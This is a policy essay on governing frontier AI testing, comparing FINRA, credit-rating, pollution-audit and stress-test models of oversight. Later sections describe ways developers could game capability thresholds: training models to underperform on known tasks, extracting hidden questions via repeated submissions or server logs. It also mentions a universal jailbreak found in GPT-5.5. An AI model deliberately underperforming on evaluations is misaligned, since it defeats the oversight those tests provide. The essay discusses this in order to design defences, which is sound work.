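A company can benefit from the consultation without lying. Suppose the body proposes ten benchmarks, and all ten contain some faulty questions. A company whose model scores too high on two of them can report the faults in those two and keep quiet about the other eight. The body drops the two for sound technical reasons, and the company gets the test it wanted. The body could guard against this by checking all ten equally carefully, but in its early years it would depend on the labs for people who know how to do that.

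Hassabis expects Frontier Lab status to carry prestige, so some companies may want to be covered. That is plausible while the duties are voluntary, and a smaller lab might lobby for a lower threshold so that it qualifies. Prestige will matter much less once failing a test can keep a product off the market.

### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees about 3,500 brokerage firms and 620,000 brokers, according to Financial Advisor's *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing* (2026). US law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join, and FINRA charges them fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. A brokerage that dislikes a rule therefore can't stop paying and stay in business, whereas an AI company could while Hassabis's scheme was voluntary. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes the general point that a self-regulatory body binds only its members, so it can't reach a company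 that stays out or someone who retrains an open-weight model.

FINRA cannot change its rules alone. After its board approves a proposal, FINRA files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. FINRA's *Report on June Meeting* (2026) lists proposals that it planned to file. The SEC can take months over a proposal. An SEC (2026) release dated 23 April dealt with a rule change that FINRA filed on 22 January. If an AI body updated its tests every quarter and the SEC took that long over each update, each new set would be due for replacement by the time it was approved. Congress could exempt the tests from SEC approval, but then the public overseer would have no say in the decisions that determine which companies are covered.

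FINRA's board has 16 to 25 members, with more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Three of the seven come from firms with up to 150 registered brokers and other staff, one from a mid-size firm, and three from firms with 500 or more. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends. The public majority's independence therefore depends partly on who sits on that committee.

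The public majority on FINRA's board grew out of a scandal. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to adequately oversee the Nasdaq stock market, which it then owned, and that Nasdaq's dealers had unduly influenced its regulatory work. The resulting order required substantial public and non-industry representation. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). On the smallest board this would allow, the industry would have seven seats, the public five, and the chief executive one. The industry could also hold a majority on the nominating committee, which would give it more influence over the choice of public governors.

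FINRA argues that the conflict of interest behind the 1996 order disappeared when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006. It adds that its professional staff decide on enforcement, that members take no part in judging cases, and that the SEC still supervises it. These are good reasons to treat FINRA differently from its predecessor. They would not help an AI body much, because its conflict would be permanent as long as its members sold the models whose release depended on its tests.

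### FINRA's record

Critics accuse FINRA of being too lenient with large firms. Senator Elizabeth Warren says it favours the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it restricted none, while SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG used only public information, so FINRA may have had other information that justified not restricting some of them, but that is harder to believe of all 13.

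Small firms, by contrast, complain of harsh treatment. The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* reports that FINRA brought 103 formal actions against them in 2025, 27% more than the year before, even though its disciplinary actions fell overall. This pattern is consistent with large members having more influence, but small firms may also have broken more rules that year. The article also cites a finding that about 30% of the brokers FINRA sanctions are still active in the industry within two years.

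At a House hearing in March 2026, members of both parties questioned whether FINRA should exist (Rozen, 2026, *Lawmakers Question Finra's Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes*). Representative Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, has introduced a bill that would hand much of its work to the SEC. The best argument for FINRA is that somebody has to supervise 3,500 firms, and The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* raises the question of whether the SEC could take over. That argument doesn't apply to an AI body, which would have far fewer companies to supervise, perhaps a dozen.

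The law also limits what a private regulator can do. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably face the same challenge, and a review lasting several months would be very costly for the developer.

### The Treasury plan

The administration was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it in July. The plan would have given AI companies, and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks, a larger role in setting safety standards.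 It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what it would test, or what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice in terms of AI expertise, but Kahn explains that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

Hassabis's idea had unusually broad support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who opposes most AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) still described it as stalled on 28 August.

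In mid-September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The administration then turned to its voluntary accord with the leading companies. By early December it had not announced an order creating the new body, which Hassabis had told Axios he hoped to see operating before the end of the year.

### The argument for industry funding

Hassabis argues that the body needs substantial funding to attract world-class experts and pay for computing. A fuller case for letting an industry-funded body write the tests has four premises:

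1. Testing frontier models takes scarce experts and a great deal of compute, which the government is unlikely to pay for.
2. Legislatures are too slow to keep the tests up to date.
3. AI companies know the most about how their models work and fail.
4. A body can accept the companies' money and knowledge without letting them control its decisions.

Testing is expensive, and it is reasonable to charge the companies that create the risk. Congress could do that with a compulsory levy and give the money to a body in which the companies have no say. Suppose the body needs $500 million a year and five companies provide $100 million each. If the payments are voluntary, one dissatisfied company can cut the budget by a fifth. A levy would prevent this. The US Food and Drug Administration already charges drug companies fees under a statute, but the industry still has some leverage because Congress has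 to renew the fees every five years and the agency negotiates with the companies beforehand.

Legislatures are slow, which is a reason to delegate the power to update thresholds, but a public body can update them as quickly as a private one. South Korea's government can amend its compute threshold by decree. A private body that needed the SEC's approval for each change might well be slower.

Outsiders can test companies' models well when they have access, even though the companies know their own models best. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, gives this example and adds that the evaluators at METR had a month of access to unreleased models at four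 companies in spring 2026.

The companies granted this access voluntarily, and they could refuse it next time. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe access today as discretionary, covered by non-disclosure agreements, and negotiated release by release. They propose putting multi-year funding and access, including to models that companies use only internally, into the same agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. A legal right of access would be stronger still, and it would give a publicly funded tester most of the knowledge that supposedly only an industry-funded body can get.

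That leaves the premise that a body can take the companies' money without giving them influence. Economists have studied this in other industries.

### When borrowers began paying for bond ratings

Nguyen and colleagues consider the "issuer-pays" system of credit ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's started charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Nguyen and colleagues blame this system for undermining public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

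Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P changed its fees. The comparison with Moody's matters because bonds as a whole might have become safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moody's average rating rose from 15.0 to 15.2 on a 20-point scale while S&P's rose from 14.6 to 15.2. Healthier borrowers could explain the 0.2-point rise at Moody's, but the extra 0.4 points at S&P would need another explanation.

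The actual ratings followed this pattern. When S&P charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did, and the difference disappeared once S&P charged issuers. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or was a weaker borrower. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected the other bonds too.

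However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default after they started charging issuers, relative to agencies that charged investors. On this interpretation, S&P's earlier ratings had been too low. Issuers may share more information with an agency they pay, which could explain the improvement. The two results are compatible, since an agency can learn more from its clients and still give the most valuable ones the benefit of the doubt.

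Charging someone else would not remove every conflict either. Some newer credit rating agencies have gone back to charging investors, and *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that some people expect this to align incentives better. But an investor who already owns a bond loses money if the agency downgrades it.

For AI, the rating studies suggest that an evaluator paid directly by a developer may understand the model better but also be lenient in close cases, which any threshold creates. Hassabis's body would have less incentive to be lenient than a rating agency, because companies would pay into a common budget instead of paying for each test. But its leniency would be harder to detect. Enough bonds default for researchers to check later whether the ratings were right, whereas if AI catastrophes are as rare as hoped, a lenient evaluator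 could go undetected for years.

### The Gujarat experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest in the old one.

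Under the new system, the plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

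The equivalent for AI would be to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. A central office would assign the evaluator, pay it from the common fund, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Under the voluntary accord of September 2026, each company instead hires its own auditor. We can't tell from the experiment which measure matters most, because the plants received random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. A government that copied only the common fund might get much less of the benefit.

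The comparison has other limits. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while there are only about a dozen frontier developers and perhaps a handful of organisations able to test their models. With three evaluators, a developer has a one-in-three chance of guessing which it will get and could try to befriend all of them. Repeat tests are also harder to interpret for AI models than for pollution, where a technician can take a second reading with the same kind of instrument. If a second team gets a model to do something dangerous and the first team did not, the first team may have been dishonest or just less skilful.

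More importantly, the auditors in Gujarat were verifiers who measured pollution against a limit the government had already set. The experiment did not test what would have happened if the factories had paid the people who chose the limit. Rating agencies do write their own scales, but Jiang and colleagues studied how S&P applied its scale to particular bonds. There is therefore good evidence that payment can distort a verifier's work, but no comparable experiment on standard-setters. It would be surprising if standard-setters were immune. A lenient standard helps every company it exempts, rather than one company at a time as a lenient verifier does, and nobody can expose it by repeating a measurement.

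### Separate money for separate jobs

Nguyen, Tabassi and colleagues would divide the body Hassabis proposes into three parts with separate funding. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The first part would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would take no money from AI companies. The second would build and maintain shared testing tools, which the companies would fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons. The third would run the evaluations and would be made up of institutions with a record of serving the public interest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining RAND, a research organisation that can handle classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

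Suppose the law covers any model that can break into a well-defended company network without help. The specification defines "well defended" and sets how often the model must succeed. The tool is the simulated network, and the evaluation is the attempt to break in. Under this plan, Google could pay for the simulated network but not for the people who decide how often a model must succeed.

This division answers the cost objection quite well, because the companies would fund the expensive part. Forty specialists at $500,000 each could write the specifications for $20 million a year, far less than large-scale testing would cost. But Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a source for the neutral money. A legislature could withhold it, and a foundation whose wealth consists of shares in AI companies would hardly be neutral.

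Industry funding for tools also carries some risk. If the simulated network stops every attempt after two hours, a model that needs three hours will fail, and its developer may escape coverage. An engineer might have chosen two hours just to reduce computing costs. The specification would have to fix such settings, or a company could influence the threshold through the software without changing the written standard.

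Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's composition can keep it independent of the industry. They write that FINRA relied on public governors outnumbering industry ones, but that there are concerns about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change and gradually shift the board's priorities. FINRA's November 2026 request supports their doubt more directly, since it would remove the public majority altogether. Separate budgets can change too, but a company would find it harder to influence three organisations than one.

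They also want the results of any early evaluation to be treated as provisional, because the science of measuring frontier models is immature. This is a reason to be cautious about Hassabis's second stage, when a failed test could keep a product off the market.

### A government agency

A public agency could write the tests with tax money and compel companies to cooperate. In his June proposals, Dario Amodei favoured a similar system, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The usual objection is that agencies pay too little to attract experts. The AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5 suggests that a government can overcome this problem if it makes the effort.

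Political control is a more serious problem. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can dismiss the head of any federal agency except the Federal Reserve. An official who refused to raise a threshold for a company the president favoured, or to lower it for one he disliked, could lose the job. Politics can also affect appointments. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice for director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months.

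This objection also applies to Hassabis's body, because the president can now also dismiss the SEC commissioners who would approve its rules. If the body reported to a Treasury official, as in the Treasury plan Gadinis describes, the president would need to pressure only one person. An industry-funded regulator under such an overseer could be open to influence from both the companies and the White House. A private board would at least make political interference slower and more visible, because the overseer would have to reject the board's decisions or replace its members.

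### Competing private verifiers

The government could also set the target and let private organisations compete to check whether companies meet it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator, and the government would inspect the regulators and withdraw the licences of those that missed its targets. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act are similar. Competition should reward verifiers who find cheaper and better tests, which a monopoly has less reason to look for.

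Letting developers choose their verifiers could also reward leniency. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five years. Failing the client's model could cost the verifier $10 million. If government inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a false pass, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh that loss. A small verifier would go bankrupt before paying that much, so the penalty wouldn't deter it enough. The inspectors would have to catch many more false passes, for example by repeating half of the tests.

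*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an oversight institution that would set baseline standards for auditors, check their work, withdraw credentials and impose fines. This would help, but the system would then depend on a public body with enough expertise to judge the verifiers, and private verification was supposed to supply that expertise. The government could also assign verifiers at random, as in Gujarat. That would remove most of the reward for leniency, along with the competition for clients. Verifiers could still compete on accuracy if those whose results were confirmed by repeat testing received more assignments.

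Using private verifiers leaves open who chooses the target. If the target is "no model that gives substantial help to a bioweapons attack", each verifier has to decide how much help is substantial, which makes it a standard-setter too. Public targets limit this discretion only when they are specific enough to test.

### An independent standards board

Gadinis would let a private board write the standard, modelled on the boards that write accounting rules, and have auditors check each company against it. His main example began in 1973, when professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. Their members ran it for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it became more independent. In 2001 the founders replaced it with a board whose members work full time, have no ties to firms, and are paid by a foundation they don't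 control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

The limited veto is the most useful feature for AI. A regulator that wanted to help a particular company could only do so by blocking a board member, months or years before knowing how that person would vote on a threshold. The companies could fund the foundation but would have no votes on the standard. This arrangement protects the board from an individual company better than Hassabis's design does, but the foundation needs reliable income, preferably from a levy.

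The accounting board has given in to political pressure before. In October 2008, European governments wanted relief for their banks, and the European Union threatened to change a rule on how banks value their assets if the board didn't. The board hurriedly changed the rule without its normal public consultation. A private board's standards have legal force only if a government recognises them, so any government with an important market can threaten to stop recognising them. An AI board would face the same threat from a president who wanted to spare one company.

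The accounting board also took 28 years to become independent, and did so only after the SEC made recognition conditional on reform. AI developers don't have an established profession of outside auditors to build on, and their products change much faster than accounting does. Congress could avoid a long transition like this by refusing to recognise any board that started with industry members, which would rule out the body Hassabis proposed in July.

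## Do consultation and publication limit the problem?

Consultation and publication are the standard remedies for undue influence on a regulator, and they would help with AI thresholds. A body that has to publish its proposals and wait for comments finds it harder to give in to pressure. In October 2008 the international accounting board skipped its usual consultation because European governments wanted a quick change. Consultation still favours companies, which comment more than anyone else and usually to more effect, and a regulator that publishes too much about a test can make it useless.

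### What each tool should expose

Notice and comment lets outsiders challenge arguments made to a regulator in private. For example, a regulator might want to raise the threshold on a hacking test from 60 to 70 after a company privately argued for the change. Once the proposal is public, a rival or an academic can dispute the company's argument.

To challenge a proposal, critics need the evidence file, which holds the test results, studies and company submissions behind it. If a developer ran 13 tests and submitted 12 results, critics can't tell from the file that one is missing. But an outside tester who repeats the work and gets a dangerous result can point out that it conflicts with the submitted results.

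A regulator that must give reasoned answers to comments can't collect them and then ignore them. If commenters show that models scoring 65 can already break into hospital networks, the regulator has to explain why it still prefers a threshold of 70, and a court can examine the explanation. The Federal Reserve published reasoned replies to comments on the scenarios for its 2026 bank stress tests.

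Meeting logs record who met officials, when and about what. A record of six meetings with one developer in the month before a change can help a journalist or a court decide what to investigate, though it doesn't prove capture. The political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee used logs to study meetings at the White House office that reviews US regulations. According to a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports stronger regulation, they found that rules changed more when interest groups lobbied more, and that the process tended to favour business.

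Conflict-of-interest declarations show who stands to gain from a decision. Matt Clifford, who chaired the UK's research funding agency ARIA, told officials in July 2026 that he planned to join Anthropic. They agreed in August that he would withdraw from decisions that could benefit the company, according to the science minister's letter to a parliamentary committee (McDonald, 2026). The public learned of the job on 2 September, and Clifford resigned four days later. For the handover period, the government also told him to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. A member of a threshold-setting body who had a similar job offer would have to withdraw from nearly all of the body's work, since a threshold affects all the developers near it.

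Expert panels reduce a regulator's dependence on the industry's knowledge, but they work less well if the experts depend on industry money. This was a common worry among the people Wei and colleagues interviewed. Wei and colleagues recommend remedies including independent funding for AI research and more technical expertise in government and civil society.

| Tool | Influence it should expose or weaken | How a company could get round it |
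|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Private agenda-setting | Settle the text with officials before they publish it |
| Evidence file | Selective release of information | Claim trade secrecy, or never run the inconvenient test |
| Reasoned answers | One-sided reliance on a company's arguments | Submit more material than staff can answer |
| Meeting logs | Private lobbying | Work through trade associations and informal contacts |
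| Conflict-of-interest declarations | Jobs, shares and funding | Offer the job after the decision |
| Expert panel | Dependence on industry expertise | Fund the experts' research |

*What the main tools of openness can do about influence on a threshold.*

### Whose comments change the rules?

The best-known evidence that consultation can favour industry is *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006). Yackee and Yackee examined more than 30 rules that US agencies had worked on between 1994 and 2001, along with almost 1,700 public comments. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, then checked which way each rule had moved between the proposed and final versions. Final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, and business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Other commenters had no such influence.

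This is a correlation, and businesses may have persuaded the agencies because they had better evidence. The study also didn't measure whether the changes left the public worse off, so by Carpenter and Moss's tests it doesn't establish capture. Most of the rules were obscure and drew few comments, which makes the study weaker evidence about famous controversies. But a technical amendment to a compute threshold might well be obscure too.

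Companies dominated the writing of US air pollution rules even before the formal comments began. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 proceedings in which the Environmental Protection Agency set standards for toxic emissions. Regulated firms dominated the informal meetings with officials and submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments, which an agency has to answer for its rule to survive a lawsuit. Groups representing people who would breathe the cleaner air filed only a few general comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. The duty to answer detailed comments therefore mostly protected the companies that could afford to write them.

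Later work is less bleak. The Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy* describes research by the political scientist Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies do change their rules in response to interest groups, especially when a coalition brings together different kinds of organisation. A small developer, a consumer group and a university that agreed on a threshold might have more influence if they commented together than separately. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that coalitions do better when they win support from more members of Congress, though legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

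Businesses are also divided on AI. If a large developer asks for a lower threshold, start-ups that would then be covered have good reason to object. Both sides may still favour a test that no company fails, so consultation comments would be least useful for deciding how strict the rule should be.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union has already held a large consultation on its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting the code in four working groups in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could give feedback, according to Euronews (2025).

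Developers of the models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. The Commission had announced these workshops at the start, explaining that developers were the Code's main addressees, and promised to make minutes available to the other participants. Article 56 of the AI Act gives this arrangement some support, since it lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in "drawing up" a code, while civil society and academics may "support the process".

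In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl alleged in *Coded for Privileged Access* that this structure had let large technology companies weaken the Code. Their investigation drew on interviews and lobbying papers, including one in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, the companies with privileged access included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, while many other participants could do little more in the large online meetings than submit questions and vote on them.

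The campaigners then prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that consultancies helping the Commission with the Code had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). In late June, after the general feedback rounds had ended, Nemitz and Oueslati objected that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access (2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*).

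The Commission responded to criticism about access by essentially describing the design it had already announced, with extra meetings for the companies that would have to follow the Code and written feedback from everyone else. The chairs also pointed to the feedback process. In their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they invited all participants to comment by 30 March and promised to use the responses in the final text. They also put the draft on a website with explanations for people who had not followed the earlier rounds. These measures show that others had a say, but they don't rebut the criticism that developers had more.

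The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider. This change fits the campaigners' account particularly well, because developers had wanted a shorter compulsory list. But the chairs also had a legal reason for it, since the AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models, and a weak model can discriminate too. Publishing minutes of the developers' workshops alongside each draft would have helped outsiders judge which reason mattered more.

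Industry was unhappy as well. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, complained that the drafting had gone "off track" early on and departed from what lawmakers had agreed. The final Code arrived in July 2025 instead of May (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*), and Meta refused to sign it. Meta evidently didn't get everything it wanted, but companies could still have weakened the Code.

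A shorter consultation on the Commission's guidelines changed two numbers, including the amount of training computation above which a model counts as general-purpose. In April 2025 the Commission proposed 10^22 operations. In July, after the comments, the final guidelines set the figure at 10^23 and added a condition about what the model can generate. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The change exempted many small models from the basic duties. It did not affect the threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk, which the Commission can change only by delegated act.

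The other change concerned firms that modify someone else's model. The Commission had proposed to count such a firm as a provider once it used a third of the general threshold, about 3.3 × 10^21 operations. The final guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the original model's compute. A firm that uses 5 × 10^21 operations to adapt a model trained with 10^24 would have been a provider under the proposal but isn't under the final guidelines. Both changes helped small firms, so consultation doesn't only help the largest companies. But the Commission was also getting technical advice while the comments came in, and we can't tell from the new figures alone whether the comments or the advice had more effect.

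### The Federal Reserve's secret models

Consultation on a test creates another problem, because people who know how a test works can prepare for it. US banks and the Federal Reserve argued about this for years. Each year the Fed imagines a severe recession, feeds data from the large banks into its own models, and estimates how much each bank would lose. The result determines how much capital the bank must hold. Suppose a bank's capital starts at 13% of its risk-weighted assets and the Fed estimates that it would fall to 9%. The bank must then hold about four percentage points more than the legal minimum, or about $20 billion if it has $500 billion in such assets.

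The Fed published the recession scenario and described its models in outline, but kept their full details confidential because it feared that banks would game them. For example, a model might predict a 5% loss on every office loan, whether the building is in a thriving city or a declining one. A bank that knew this could sell its safest office loans and buy the riskiest, which pay more interest, without holding more capital. The Fed also worried that banks would copy its models and stop looking for dangers the models missed, so the banks would all make the same mistakes.

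Publishing a model can also make a regulator less likely to update it. In 2001, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies, published the full details of their stress test in a rule. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists in the Federal Reserve system, showed in 2015 that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that this was one reason the model badly underestimated mortgage losses. The companies kept passing the test until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. The need for new rulemaking probably discouraged updates, and an AI test would become outdated much sooner than a mortgage model.

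The banks replied that the Fed was setting binding requirements with models nobody outside the Fed could check. Their required capital also changed unpredictably from year to year, which made planning difficult. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the system, and banking groups sued it that month for more transparency and a say in the rules. Hintze (2026) points out that the largest banks had long wanted these reforms, as had Randal Quarles, the Fed's head of supervision from 2017 to 2021.

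In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models for comment. Michelle Bowman, by then its vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave banks' capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that took account of the comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). The comments made little difference to the final 2026 scenarios, which were substantially similar to the proposed ones.

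The Fed's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. The Fed expects its changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, according to Bao (2026) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Averaging should have this effect if results vary independently, because the requirement changes by (*x*₃ − *x*₁)/2 instead of *x*₃ − *x*₂, where *x*₃ is this year's result and *x*₂ and *x*₁ are the two before it. But if a bank suddenly becomes riskier, its requirement will reflect only half of the change in the first year.

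Michael Barr, who had led the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, cast the dissenting vote. He warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the tests and leave banks less resilient. Banking groups said that openness would make the tests more accurate. Nobody can yet say who is right, because the banks have not faced a requirement calculated under the new system. The Fed kept one useful defence against gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count, so a bank that arranges its investments to survive one set may do badly in the other.

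### Publishing a test without its questions

An AI regulator has an option besides the Fed's old policy and its new one. It can keep a test's questions or tasks secret while explaining almost everything else about the test. A bank test, by contrast, consists largely of formulas, so anyone who has read them can work out the result.

For a held-out hacking test of 200 tasks, the regulator could publish the skill it tests, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. It could also publish the scoring rule, including how many attempts a model gets, how long each lasts, and which tools it may use. It should give the threshold, say 60% of the tasks, and the reason for it, such as evidence that models above 60% usually broke into a realistic copy of a hospital's network while models below 50% rarely did. Commenters could then challenge the reason with their own experiments,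 and the published details wouldn't help a developer train its model to fail particular tasks.

The regulator should also publish the margin of error. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the skill, the score of a model with a true success rate of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A score of 62% is therefore weak evidence that a model is over the 60% threshold.

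Sample tasks give developers warning, but a few are not enough. If a model's true rate is 60%, its score on 20 samples has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so it could easily score anywhere from 40% to 80%. With 150 samples, the standard error falls to 4 points. A regulator could reach that number by replacing some of the hidden tasks each year and publishing the old ones, as schools do with past exam papers.

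Published old tasks would also help the regulator catch cheating. If a model succeeds at 40% of the published tasks but 65% of equally difficult hidden ones, its developer may have trained it to fail the tasks it had seen. The regulator would have to check that the two sets were equally difficult, which it could do by running several other companies' models on both.

### How repeated attempts leak a hidden test

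Every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt studied this problem in *The Ladder* (2015), which covers machine-learning competitions where contestants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They showed how a contestant could climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the subject.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, a contestant submits 100 sets of random answers, most of which score between 47% and 53%. The contestant reverses every answer in any set that scores below 50%, so that 48% becomes 52%, then takes a majority vote of the sets on each question. Each set is right only slightly more often than chance, but the small advantages add up, and the combined answers score about 60%. With 10,000 sets, the combined answers would score over 99%, but the contestant would still get about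 50% on new questions.

The false gain grows roughly in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of hidden questions, until it nears the maximum. Adding hidden questions reduces the gain, but if a contestant submits ten times as often, the test needs ten times as many questions to keep the gain the same.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, is to report only clear improvements. The organiser chooses a minimum step, say one percentage point, and shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's best so far by more than that. If the best score is 60% and the next three submissions score 60.4%, 59.8% and 60.7%, the leaderboard still shows 60%. If the fourth scores 62.3%, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and shows 62%. The contestant can't use the small random differences in the first three scores because they never appear.

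Scores can clearly improve only so many times between the lowest and the highest, so even thousands of submissions reveal little. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the gap between the displayed score and the true quality of the best submission is at most proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test questions. On a test with 1,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 12%. They also reran the submissions from a real competition and found that the Ladder ranked contestants much as the ordinary leaderboard had, so honest contestants lost little.

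An AI regulator would have to adapt the method to report only clear falls in the score, because a developer trying to stay below a threshold wants a low one. The guarantee is weak for short tests, because the cube root means that halving the possible error takes about eight times as many questions. A test of 200 long hacking tasks would get little formal protection. Limiting each developer to two or three official attempts would be simpler, and a regulator could combine that limit with the Ladder.

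Consultation and publication don't protect a test if the developer can read the questions. When a regulator tests a model hosted on the developer's servers, the questions pass through those servers and may end up in the developer's logs. The first official attempt could then reveal the whole test. To prevent this, the model has to run somewhere the developer can't watch, or the developer has to accept inspections of its logs.

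### What METR saw at Anthropic

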